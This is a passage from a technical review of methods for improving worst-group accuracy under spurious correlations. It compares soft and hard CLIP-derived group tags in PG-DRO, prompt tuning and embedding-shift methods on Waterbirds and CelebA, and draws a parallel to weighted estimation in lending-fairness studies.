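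*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong class labels spread evenly over the data with wrong class labels only in minority groups. An existing method for correcting noisy labels handled the evenly spread errors but did much worse with the concentrated ones, even when the overall amount of noise was moderate. On Waterbirds, mislabeling 20% of the minority images would affect 48 images, or 1% of the training set. Wrong tags can also be concentrated in minority groups, and a test that flips tags evenly would not reveal the effect of that concentration.

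## Using probabilities instead of hard tags

A landbird image with a 51% probability of a water background gets the same hard tag as one with a 99% probability. Ghosal and Li argue that hard tags therefore lose information about ambiguous images, such as a bird in front of a pond with trees behind it. They developed PG-DRO ("probabilistic group" DRO), a version of group DRO that trains on the probabilities instead.

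In their experiments, soft tags from CLIP gave better worst-group accuracy than hard tags, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the soft tags. When the groups are very unequal, soft tags can also weaken the correction that retraining is meant to provide.

### The PG-DRO objective

For an image $x$ with class $y$, PG-DRO uses a vector with one entry for each group:

$$Q(x)_g = \begin{cases} p(a \mid x) & \text{if } g = (y, a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

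The class label is known, so only the groups of that class get nonzero probabilities, which add up to one. A landbird image with a 65% probability of a water background gets 0.35 for landbirds on land, 0.65 for landbirds on water, and 0 for both groups of waterbirds.

The soft size of a group is the sum of its entries over all $N$ training images, $\tilde n_g = \sum_i Q(x_i)_g$. PG-DRO then minimises

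$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(x_i)_g \, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}$$

The first term is the group's average loss, with each image weighted by its probability of belonging to the group. The second is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues introduced for group DRO. They found that even with a strong penalty on large parameters, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest.

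The constant $C$ sets the size of the allowance. With $C = 2$, it is 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The allowance doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it has no gradient. But it raises the score used in training to pick the worst group, and it raises it more for small groups, so they get more weight.

If every probability is 0 or 1, the soft size $\tilde n_g$ becomes the ordinary group size $n_g$, and the sum includes only the images with that tag. The objective is then group DRO with the allowance, or plain group DRO if $C$ is also zero.

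### Hard and soft tags compared

Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft tags from CLIP and from taggers trained on attribute labels. The table gives the retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Source of the tags | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Supervised, all validation labels | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
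| Supervised, 5% of the labels | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Semi-supervised, all validation labels | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of the labels | 87.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

Soft tags did better than hard tags in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain was 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. With CLIP's tags, average accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.2% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and falling from 93.2% to 92.7% on CelebA.

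The soft-tag results for CLIP are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. Ghosal and Li give no standard deviations for the hard-tag results. If those also came from three runs with the same spread, the gain on Waterbirds would be nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on CelebA would be less than one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

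Ghosal and Li also write that, on both datasets, soft tags from CLIP beat those from the supervised tagger with 5% of the labels. Their figures support this only for Waterbirds, where the difference is just 0.2 points.

### Whether the soft tags cause the gain

These consistent gains could have a cause other than the soft tags, such as better tuning. For PG-DRO on images, Ghosal and Li searched over 54 combinations of three learning rates, three penalties and six values of $C$ from 0 to 5. They don't say whether they ran the same search for the hard-tag versions.

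The choice of $C$ makes a bigger difference than the reported gain from soft tags. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 5.1 points higher with $C = 2$ than with $C = 0$. Hard labels also benefit from a positive $C$, by about 6 points in the Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues, so a hard-tag baseline with $C = 0$ would start at a large disadvantage.

Soft tags may even have done harm. The best value of $C$ was 2 with all the validation labels, so the 5.1-point difference probably refers to the supervised tagger, whose soft tags gave 91.0%. Without the allowance, they would have given about 86%, less than the 88.0% for hard tags from the same tagger. Hard tags were better on equal terms if their runs had no allowance, but if those runs had a well-chosen one, soft tags added the full three points.

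The semi-supervised rows have another problem, because their hard-tag figures seem to come from Nam and colleagues, whose set-up evidently differed. With true labels, group DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds in Nam and colleagues' experiments and 90.7% in Ghosal and Li's. This 1.5-point difference could account for most of the 2.0-point gain in the semi-supervised row.

The best evidence for soft tags comes from CivilComments, a text dataset where the task is to detect toxic comments. PG-DRO reached 73.6% accuracy in the worst group, against 69.9% for the hard-tag method of Nam and colleagues. The best $C$ there was 0, so the allowance can't explain the difference. But the taggers and the tuning may have differed, and both methods had large standard deviations of about 2 points.

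Ghosal and Li also compared hard and soft tags from the same tagger on artificial data. The training set had 4,000 points, 95% of them in the two majority groups. Each point had two features, one that depended on the class and one that depended on the spurious attribute. A small network learned to tag the attribute from 100 labelled points. Worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with hard tags and 90.8% with soft tags. The best possible classifier that uses only the class feature would get about 92%.

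This is a large effect. The hard tags were wrong because the tagger had learned a poor rule from its 100 examples. If these had the same mix as the training data, only about five came from minority groups. The data were not ambiguous. The attribute feature averages −1 for one attribute value and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.22, so a cut-off at zero would mistag about four points in a million. The test suggests that soft tags can limit the damage from a badly trained tagger, which differs from the benefit Ghosal and Li describe for mixed backgrounds.

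A fair comparison would use the same CLIP scores for hard and soft tags, the same search over $C$, and several temperatures. The paper lists the learning rate, penalty, number of epochs, batch size and $C$ for its best runs, but no temperature. The temperature was probably well below 1, since CLIP's soft tags carry almost no information at a temperature of 1.

### Leakage from the large groups

With soft tags, every image in a large group adds a little to the soft size of the small group in its class. If each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water has a 5% probability of land, together they add about 53 to the soft size of the group for waterbirds on land. The 56 true members of that group add only about 45 if each has an 80% probability of land.

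True members then make up 46% of the soft group. This figure can be compared with the purity of a pseudo group, which was 72% with CLIP's hard tags. In this simple example, hard tags would be perfect because every probability is on the correct side of one half.

Real scores vary within each group, which the bell-curve model from the section on cut-offs can account for. The model also requires the standard deviation of the difference in similarity within a group. The papers discussed here don't report it, so the table assumes 0.02. If the true value were half as large, each row would apply at half the temperature. The last column gives the share of the waterbirds' total training weight that goes to those on land when both pseudo groups have equal weight.

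| Temperature | Soft size from the 56 on land | Soft size from the 1,057 on water | Purity | Weight share of waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tags | 47 | 18 | 72% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 46 | 28 | 62% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 43 | 60 | 42% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 39 | 150 | 21% | 11% |
| 1 | 28 | 517 | 5% | 5% |

Lowering the temperature moves the soft tags towards the hard ones. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, waterbirds on land get little more than half the weight share they would get with hard tags, and the share for landbirds on water falls from 32% to 19%. At a temperature of 1, the correction disappears, and waterbirds on land get the same 5% as in ordinary training.

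Group DRO can make up for some of this by giving the minority pseudo group more weight, but the pseudo group's purity limits how much this helps. At a temperature of 0.01, true waterbirds on land would receive only 42% of their class's weight even if their pseudo group got all of it. Leakage also narrows the gap in loss between the two pseudo groups. If the loss within each true group is unrelated to the probabilities, this gap is 41% of the true gap, compared with 71% for hard tags.

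The allowance for small groups also shrinks, because it depends on the soft size. With $C = 2$, it falls from 0.27 at the true size of 56 images to 0.20 at a soft size of about 104. A larger $C$ can offset this, which is another reason to tune $C$ separately for hard and soft tags.

### Leakage and calibration

Much of this leakage comes from poorly calibrated probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, 5% of the waterbirds given a 5% probability of land are on land, and the same holds for every other probability. The group's soft size then equals its true size on average. In the example above, the soft size was 98 for a group of 56 because none of the images with a 5% probability were on land.

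The probabilities have to be calibrated within each class, because a probability that is right for birds in general can be wrong for waterbirds, which are on land much less often. In the bell-curve model, probabilities calibrated for waterbirds give a purity of 70% and a weight share of 36%, almost the same as hard tags. Calibration removes the main disadvantage of soft tags, but it doesn't give waterbirds on land more weight than hard tags would.

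Comparing a group's soft size with its number of hard tags is a check that needs no labels. At a temperature of 0.01, the soft size for waterbirds on land is about 104, but only 65 images have the hard tag. A gap like this suggests that many small probabilities are adding up, though it could also mean that the hard tags miss part of the group. It is a reason to look at the images or try a lower temperature.

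### The benefit for doubtful images

Soft tags change how the weight is spread within a group, as well as how much the group gets. With hard tags, an image just on one side of the cut-off can get 16 times the weight of one just on the other side. With soft tags, the weight rises gradually. If all pseudo groups have equal weight, the loss of image $i$ gets the factor

$$N \sum_g \frac{Q(x_i)_g}{\tilde n_g}$$

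The next table shows this factor for waterbirds, with the soft sizes that the bell-curve model gives at a temperature of 0.01.

| Probability of land | Factor with hard tags | Factor with soft tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 21 |
| 60% | 74 | 30 |
| 99% | 74 | 46 |

A waterbird on land that is given a 40% probability of land gets the wrong hard tag, but a soft tag gives it more than four times as much weight as the hard tag would. A waterbird on water that is given a 60% probability of land also gets the wrong hard tag, and a soft tag cuts its weight by more than half, which reduces the pressure on the network to memorise it. The drawback is that the weighting factor for clear cases drops from 74 to 46.

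Soft tags could help when CLIP misses a whole type of background, but they do little about confident errors. In the earlier example, CLIP mistagged all nine waterbirds in front of broadleaf trees, which left them with 0.4% of the waterbirds' weight. If their probability of land were 40%, close to the cut-off, soft tags would raise their share to 2.0%. If it were only 5%, their share would be 0.6%, still less than the 0.8% they have in ordinary training.

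The benefit for doubtful images could explain some of the gains that Ghosal and Li report despite the leakage. Their temperature may also have been low enough to avoid most of the leakage.

### What studies of lending add

Statisticians face a similar choice when they compare groups without knowing who belongs to each. In the United States, credit card and auto loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but they can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. They used these estimates to support a $98 million fine against an auto lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerated racial disparities.

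Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared two ways of using such estimates. The thresholded method assigns each person to a group if the probability is above a cut-off, and leaves out anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. The weighted method counts everyone in every group according to the probabilities. If $Y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$ and $Z_i$ is the information used to predict the group, the weighted estimate of the average outcome in group $a$ is

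$$\hat\mu_W(a) = \frac{\sum_i P(a \mid Z_i)\, Y_i}{\sum_i P(a \mid Z_i)}$$

This has the same form as the first term of the PG-DRO objective, with the classifier's loss as the outcome.

One of their examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. The thresholded method assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone else to group B, which gives a gap of 100 points, while the weighted method gives exactly 40.

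The weighted method is right here because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. In general, as the sample grows, its error for group $a$ approaches

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}(A = a),\, Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A = a)}$$

where $A$ is the true group. The error is zero if, among people with the same $Z$, the outcome doesn't depend on the group. In a second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. The thresholded method gives 46 points, and the weighted formula gives about 18, so both are wrong but the weighted one is much closer.

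Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the probabilities and compared the estimated approval gaps with those calculated from self-reported race. The thresholded method overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the error tended to grow with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted method underestimated the gaps because, within most tracts, lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants.

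For image tags, $Z$ is the CLIP score together with the class, $A$ is the true background and $Y$ is the classifier's loss. If the classifier still relies on the background, waterbirds on land tend to have a higher loss than waterbirds on water with the same CLIP score. The weighted estimate of the loss is then too low for waterbirds on land and too high for those on water, so PG-DRO underestimates the gap it is meant to reduce. This error shrinks as the classifier stops using the background.

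The error with hard tags has two parts, which can partly cancel. If $r$ is the tagging accuracy for the true group, the formula in Theorem 3.3 of Chen and colleagues simplifies to

$$(1 - \text{purity})\,(L_{\text{false}} - L_{\text{found}}) \;-\; (1 - r)\,(L_{\text{missed}} - L_{\text{found}})$$

Here $L_{\text{found}}$ is the average loss of the true members with the right tag, $L_{\text{missed}}$ is the average loss of the true members without it, and $L_{\text{false}}$ is the average loss of the false members. False members of a minority pseudo group are usually easier for the classifier, which lowers the estimate. The missed images may also be easier, for example because some water is visible in them, and leaving them out raises the estimate. With hypothetical losses of 1.1 for found, 0.5 for missed and 0.3 for false members, CLIP's tags would give waterbirds on land an average loss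 of 0.88 instead of the true 1.00.

These results favour the weighted method only for estimating averages, and only when the probabilities are correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately left errors in the probabilities out of their analysis. CLIP's soft tags have such errors whenever the temperature or the cut-off is wrong, and on Waterbirds these errors could easily outweigh the advantage of weighting.

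### Choosing between hard and soft tags

Without labelled images for calibration, hard tags are safer when one attribute value is rare within a class, because a small leak, like a tagging error, matters more when the groups are more unequal. In Waterbirds, an average leak of 5% from waterbirds on water almost doubles the soft size of the group of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a 5% leak from blond women would add 1,144 to the 1,387 blond men. Dark-haired people divide almost evenly between men and women, so a 5% leak from the women would add only about 5% to the soft size of the men's group, and soft tags would do little harm.

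Soft tags are a reasonable choice when the labelled sample is large enough to calibrate the probabilities in each class, particularly if many images have mixed backgrounds. The sample must include enough minority images to check, for example, that about 5% of the images given a 5% probability actually have the attribute. Calibrated soft tags also make sense for estimating a group's average loss or accuracy.

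Users with attribute labels for a validation set can train with hard tags and with soft tags at two or three temperatures, try the same values of $C$ for each, and compare worst-group accuracy on the validation images. If the best soft-tag run uses a very low temperature, its tags are nearly hard, so the simpler hard tags will probably do just as well.

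## What retraining on the tags achieves

A classifier retrained on CLIP's tags usually has almost as high a worst-group accuracy as one retrained on true attribute labels. In three papers that make this comparison on images, worst-group accuracy with the tags ranges from 2.7 points lower to 1.5 points higher than with true labels.

The papers differ in how much of the classifier they train. Ghosal and Li train a whole ResNet-50, about 25.6 million parameters, with PG-DRO, their soft-tag version of group DRO. Setlur and colleagues keep CLIP's image encoder fixed and train a linear layer on its features, which they call Prompting for Robustness. Jiang and colleagues keep both of CLIP's encoders fixed and train only a few thousand numbers at the start of the text prompt, which they call debiased prompt tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "Ordinary training" means training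 the same part of the model to minimise the average loss.

| Method | Dataset | Ordinary training | CLIP's tags | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO | Waterbirds | 63.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| PG-DRO | CelebA | 47.2 | 88.8 | 88.7 |
| Prompting for Robustness | Waterbirds | 70.71 | 91.05 | 93.23 |
| Prompting for Robustness | CelebA | 54.84 | 88.05 | 90.79 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | Waterbirds | 58.4 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
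| Debiased prompt tuning | CelebA | 23.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | MetaShift | 90.8 | 93.8 | 92.3 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining on the tags achieves at least 90% of the improvement from retraining on true labels. The comparison for PG-DRO is less direct than the others because its oracle is group DRO with hard labels. With hard tags from CLIP, group DRO was 3.1 points below the oracle on Waterbirds and 0.9 points below on CelebA.

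The three oracle results for Waterbirds range from 87.1% to 93.23%, a wider spread than the gap between the results with tags and with true labels in any row. What is trained, and how, can therefore matter more than the remaining errors in the tags.

Retraining also lowers average accuracy, by about as much with CLIP's tags as with true labels. In the Waterbirds experiment by Setlur and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 98.75% with ordinary training to 94.32% with the tags and 94.40% with true labels.

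### Prompting for Robustness

The method needs images with class labels and a description of the spurious attribute. It has two stages, which come to four steps in practice:

1. Compare every training image with the prompts for the attribute values and record the best-fitting value $\hat c_i$ as its tag.
2. Put images with the same class label and tag, $(y_i, \hat c_i)$, in the same pseudo group.
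3. Compute the CLIP image features of every training image and keep the encoder fixed.
4. Train a linear layer $f$ on these features to minimise the loss of the worst pseudo group:

$$\min_f \; \max_{\hat G} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \in \hat G\big]$$

The last step uses the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues without changes.

A linear layer can only use the features the encoder provides. Setlur and colleagues trained linear layers with group DRO on three sizes of CLIP and found that both average and worst-group accuracy improved with the larger versions. A larger model can therefore help retraining, even though size did not help CLIP recognise the birds from text prompts.

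The method also works on text, with Llama 2 supplying the tags. Worst-group accuracy was 77.83% on CivilComments, against 80.21% for the oracle, and 81.28% on MultiNLI, against 81.54%. (On the chest X-rays of CXR-Drain there is no oracle to compare with.)

### Debiased prompt tuning

Debiased prompt tuning builds on an existing method called CoOp, which replaces the words before the class name with trainable vectors. The prompt for class $i$ is

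$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i]$$

where $c_i$ is the word embedding of the class name and the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$ start out random. Jiang and colleagues use 6 such vectors for Waterbirds and MetaShift and 12 for CelebA. The trained prompts then classify images in the same way as ordinary CLIP prompts.

With the image encoder fixed, this is also a linear classifier, but its weights must be embeddings that the text encoder can produce from such a prompt. A linear layer doesn't have this restriction, which may be one reason its oracle did better on Waterbirds.

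Each pseudo group $g$ gets a weight based on its size $N_g$ and on $\bar p_g$, the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct class in that group:

$$\hat w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

The method then divides this by $\sum_k \hat w_k N_k$, summed over the groups of the same class, so that every class has the same total weight. The group sizes cancel, and group $g$ receives the following share of its class's weight:

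$$\frac{e^{\eta(1-\bar p_g)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta(1-\bar p_k)}}$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour difficult groups. Suppose the average probability of the correct class is 0.6 in the minority pseudo group and 0.9 in the majority one.

| $\eta$ | Minority pseudo group's share of the class's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

At $\eta = 0$ the method is plain reweighting by group size. At higher values it behaves more like group DRO, since a group gains weight while it is doing badly and loses it as it improves. Jiang and colleagues got good results with $\eta$ between 5 and 10 and report that extremely large values can do harm. Under the formula, a very large $\eta$ gives one group nearly all the weight even when two groups differ only slightly, which may explain the harm.

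The method estimates new weights on every batch of images. A Waterbirds batch has 64 images and would contain, on average, less than one waterbird on land, so a single estimate is very noisy. The method steadies training by keeping 70% of the old weight and adding 30% of the new one at each update.

Training is quick because CLIP encodes the images only once. It took 4.7 minutes on Waterbirds and 9.3 minutes on CelebA. Contrastive adapters, which are small networks that adjust CLIP's embeddings, took 30 and 270 minutes.

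### Changing only the source of the labels

Jiang and colleagues also ran debiased prompt tuning, with the same algorithm and settings, on attribute labels from four sources: k-means clusters, the errors of an ordinary classifier, CLIP's tags and the true labels. Each cell shows two worst-group accuracies in percent, first for the labels and then for the classifier trained on them. The first row is ordinary prompt tuning, which uses no groups.

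| Source of the labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 58.4 | – / 23.9 | – / 90.8 |
| K-means | 17.9 / 47.8 | 62.4 / 83.9 | 13.3 / 92.3 |
| Classification errors | 16.1 / 63.2 | 16.5 / 55.6 | 40.3 / 91.6 |
| CLIP's tags | 72.0 / 86.5 | 97.1 / 88.4 | 85.3 / 93.8 |
| True labels | 100 / 87.1 | 100 / 88.3 | 100 / 92.3 |

Waterbirds provides the clearest evidence that CLIP's tags are better for retraining than those of the two unsupervised methods. Retraining on CLIP's tags produced a classifier 23 points better than retraining on tags from the next best source. Poor groups can do harm, as k-means clusters did on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 11 points lower than with no groups. The significant improvement that Jiang and colleagues report for k-means occurs mainly on CelebA.

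The MetaShift results don't show which source of tags is better. K-means labels were right for only 13.3% of the worst group, yet the resulting classifier matched the oracle. CLIP's lead over the oracle, 93.8% to 92.3%, is probably a difference of one photograph, since those accuracies correspond to 61 and 60 images out of 65, and most of the paper's worst-group figures for MetaShift are also multiples of 1/65.

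The experiment has two limits. It changed the validation labels along with the training labels, so a poor source could harm both training and any choice based on validation accuracy. It also used the same settings for all four sources, and these may not have been the best ones for the true labels. Group DRO with true labels, applied to the same prompts, reached 87.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, slightly more than this oracle.

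### Why tags with 72% accuracy were enough

On Waterbirds, CLIP correctly tagged only 72.0% of the worst group, but the classifier retrained on its tags came within 0.6 points of the oracle. How surprising this is depends on which group the 72.0% describes.

If it describes a minority group, little needs explaining. Suppose CLIP finds 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land and wrongly adds 18 waterbirds on water, the same number it wrongly added for Ghosal and Li. The pseudo group is then 69% pure, and under equal weighting waterbirds on land get about 35% of their class's weight, close to the 37% they got when CLIP found 47.

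However, the 72.0% probably applies to one of the large groups, for the reasons given in the section on measuring tagging accuracy. If so, one of the minority pseudo groups is at most 16% pure. This error is much more serious, but it affects only one of the two classes.

Suppose CLIP mistagged 28% of the landbirds on land but correctly tagged every landbird on water. Under equal weighting, landbirds on water would get 8% of the landbirds' weight, only slightly more than the 5% they get in ordinary training. If the waterbird tags were as accurate as Ghosal and Li's, waterbirds on land would still get 37% of the waterbirds' weight. Images whose background matches the bird would then carry about 78% of the total weight, down from 95% in ordinary training.

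Real classifiers seem to tolerate an imbalance of this size. The least accurate tagger that Ghosal and Li tested would leave about 84% of the weight on matching images, yet group DRO trained with its tags still reached 87.1% accuracy in the worst group. Debiased prompt tuning can correct a little more of the imbalance by using $\eta$ to move weight to the difficult pseudo group. But in this example, landbirds on water can't get more than 16% of their class's weight, because landbirds on land make up the other 84% of their pseudo group.

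The oracle accuracy is also fairly low. Training only the prompt reached 87.1% with perfect labels, so something other than the labels limited it. A stronger method could lose more from the same tags because it could gain more from correct ones. Prompting for Robustness is consistent with this, since it finished 2.2 points below its oracle even though its tags had a reported worst-group accuracy of 90.55%.

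### Which labels choose the final network

Researchers usually choose among trained networks by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires attribute labels for that set. A method that trains without attribute labels can therefore still need thousands of them to choose a network.

*Just Train Twice* needs true attribute labels only to choose its settings, but having too few can still lower its accuracy. Ghosal and Li quote its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7% with labels for the whole validation set, 86.9% with labels for a tenth of it and 76.0% with labels for a twentieth. On CelebA, which has a much larger validation set, labels for a twentieth were enough.

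The papers on tagging differ in how they handle this choice, and some don't explain it. The table also includes Project-Probe-Aggregate, by Zhu and colleagues, and TIE*, by Lu and colleagues.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Attribute labels for choosing the network |
|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO with CLIP | CLIP's soft tags | Source not stated |
| Prompting for Robustness | CLIP's tags | Source not stated |
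| Debiased prompt tuning | CLIP's tags | CLIP's tags |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Inferred from errors | Apparently true labels |
| TIE* | No training | No network to choose |

Ghosal and Li list the CLIP version of PG-DRO as using no group labels, but they say they select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They don't say whether the validation groups for the CLIP runs came from CLIP or from the dataset. If they came from the dataset, "no group labels" applies only to the training images, and the CelebA result depends on 19,867 validation images with group labels.

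Setlur and colleagues assume that no group labels are available, but they give no rule for choosing a network. They had no true group labels for CXR-Drain, so they could not have used any there. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it is certain only that they did not use true group labels for the training images.

Jiang and colleagues make the strongest claim of the three. They mark their method as using no annotation in the training or validation set, and their label-swap experiment changed the validation labels along with the training labels. But they don't explain how they chose $\eta$. If they chose it using accuracy on the true groups, the method still used some information from the true labels.

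Zhu and colleagues claim only that their method needs no group labels in training, which is accurate. They also tested it on BAR, a dataset with no validation set, in which each of six actions goes with a typical place, such as climbing with a rock wall. For BAR, they kept the network from the last round of training. With ViT-L/14, its accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary training, so the method can help even without using a validation set to choose the network.

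For TIE*, "no labels" has a wider meaning. It uses neither attribute labels nor class labels, because CLIP makes the predictions itself.

Choosing a network with CLIP's tags should work well when the validation set is balanced, as in Waterbirds, because the minority pseudo groups are then nearly pure. CelebA's validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set, so the pseudo group for blond men might be only about 67% pure. The next table shows how this impurity could lead to the wrong choice between two hypothetical networks.

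| | Accuracy on blond men | Accuracy on blond women | Accuracy on the pseudo group for blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 95% | 85.0% |
| Network B | 84% | 86% | 84.7% |

Network B does better on the true worst group, but network A scores better when judged by the tags, because a third of the pseudo group are women.

A user could avoid this by drawing 200 validation images from each of the four pseudo groups, correcting their tags by hand and comparing the networks on the corrected groups. The hand correction takes only 40 minutes at three seconds an image. An accuracy of about 90% measured on 200 images has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the user can spot a bad network but can't reliably rank two similar ones.

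### Finding the attribute in captions of errors

All three methods in the first table need someone to name the spurious attribute. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2024) presents Bias-to-Text, which looks for the name in a classifier's mistakes. A captioning model describes the misclassified images, and the method collects words that recur in the captions. It then uses CLIP to check whether each word fits the misclassified images of a class better than the correctly classified ones. The words that pass can serve as prompts for tagging, and training then proceeds with group DRO as before.

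On Waterbirds, captions of misclassified waterbirds would probably mention forests. Bias-to-Text uses the errors only to find the word "forest", then uses CLIP to identify which images show a forest. CLIP would therefore tag a blurred waterbird on a lake as "water" even if the classifier got the bird wrong.

This procedure needs class labels, but not attribute labels, to suggest a word. If the classifier has learned its training images perfectly, the errors have to come from images outside the training set. The words also depend on the captioning model, which may leave out a chest drain or a mark from a scanner. A frequent word may describe the class or a harmless detail instead of a spurious attribute. Someone still has to read the list and find a suitable prompt for the attribute's opposite value.

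### Using the tags without retraining

TIE* uses tags on the images it classifies to subtract the tagged background from each embedding. Lu and colleagues justify this with a model in which one coordinate of the embedding holds the spurious feature and varies around +1 or −1. For each attribute value, the best shift moves that coordinate's average to zero. This shift removes the average effect of the background without changing how the embeddings vary within a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

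| Dataset and model | CLIP unchanged | Shifted by CLIP's tags (TIE*) | Shifted by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 61.24 | 71.35 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 61.60 | 78.82 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.36 | 34.11 | 52.96 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.89 | 82.61 | 82.63 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35 | 81.98 | 84.60 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.69 | 75.30 | 75.32 |

On Waterbirds, using tags instead of true labels lowered results by 10 to 19 points, far more than in any of the retraining experiments. With ResNet-50, TIE* did slightly worse than unmodified CLIP. Wrong tags matter more here because each one affects the prediction for its own image. If CLIP tags a waterbird on land "water", the method subtracts water from a picture of a forest. In retraining, a wrong tag changes only how much one training image counts, and the other images can make up for it.

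On CelebA, where CLIP recognises gender easily, worst-group accuracy was at most 2.6 points lower after retraining on CLIP's tags than on true labels. The result was similar for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with gender as the attribute. BiomedCLIP's worst-group accuracy was 44.83% without retraining, 50.22% after retraining on its tags and 52.17% after retraining on true labels.

Even with true labels, shifting the embeddings did not reach the accuracy of the retrained classifiers. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, TIE* is 25 points below debiased prompt tuning. Retraining benefits from thousands of images with class labels, so TIE* is mainly of interest to users without such labels. They still need images to calculate the size of each shift.

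### Methods that use no tags

Retraining on CLIP's tags is not clearly better than the best methods that infer the groups without a description of the attribute. The fairest comparison is with Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), because Zhu and colleagues also tested it with prompt tuning on CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | What it trains | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
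|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased prompt tuning, CLIP's tags | Prompt | 81.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
| PPA, no tags | Prompt | 83.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| PPA, no tags | Linear layer | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

PPA did as well or slightly better on each dataset, but differences between the experiments could explain this. PPA learned 16 vectors for each group's prompt, while debiased prompt tuning learned 6 or 12. PPA also apparently chose its networks with true validation labels instead of CLIP's tags. Even ordinary prompt tuning scored 49.1% on Waterbirds for Jiang and colleagues and 61.7% for Zhu and colleagues, so a lead of 2 points is weak evidence about the groups.

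With ViT-L/14, the ranking depends on the dataset. Setlur and colleagues name both ViT-L/14 and ViT-L/16 as their model, but the contrastive adapter results they quote are for ViT-L/14.

| Method | Uses CLIP's tags | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for Robustness | Yes | 91.05 | 88.05 | – |
| Debiased prompt tuning | Yes | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| PPA with a linear layer | No | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
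| Contrastive adapter | No | 86.9 | 84.6 | 91.3 |

The results are similar for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the network that PG-DRO starts from. With CLIP's tags, it scored 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Jiang and colleagues quote 88.5% and 88.8% for *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), which infers groups from errors and then trains the network to represent images of the same class more similarly. Automatic feature reweighting (2023), which retrains only the last layer, scored slightly higher on Waterbirds (90.4%) but much lower on CelebA (82.2%).

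PPA's results also depend on how it trains once it has the groups. Its linear layer learns to predict the pseudo group $g$, not the class, with the loss

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(h_g + \tau \ln \beta_g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(h_{g'} + \tau \ln \beta_{g'})}$$

Here $h_g$ is the layer's score for the group, $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images, and $\tau$, which is close to 1, sets the strength of the correction. The term $\ln \beta_g$ is about −0.3 for a group with 73% of the images and −4.4 for one with 1.2%. During training, the correction lowers the scores of small groups the most, so the layer has to give them higher scores to compensate. After training, the method drops the correction and adds up the weights of each class's groups, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier.

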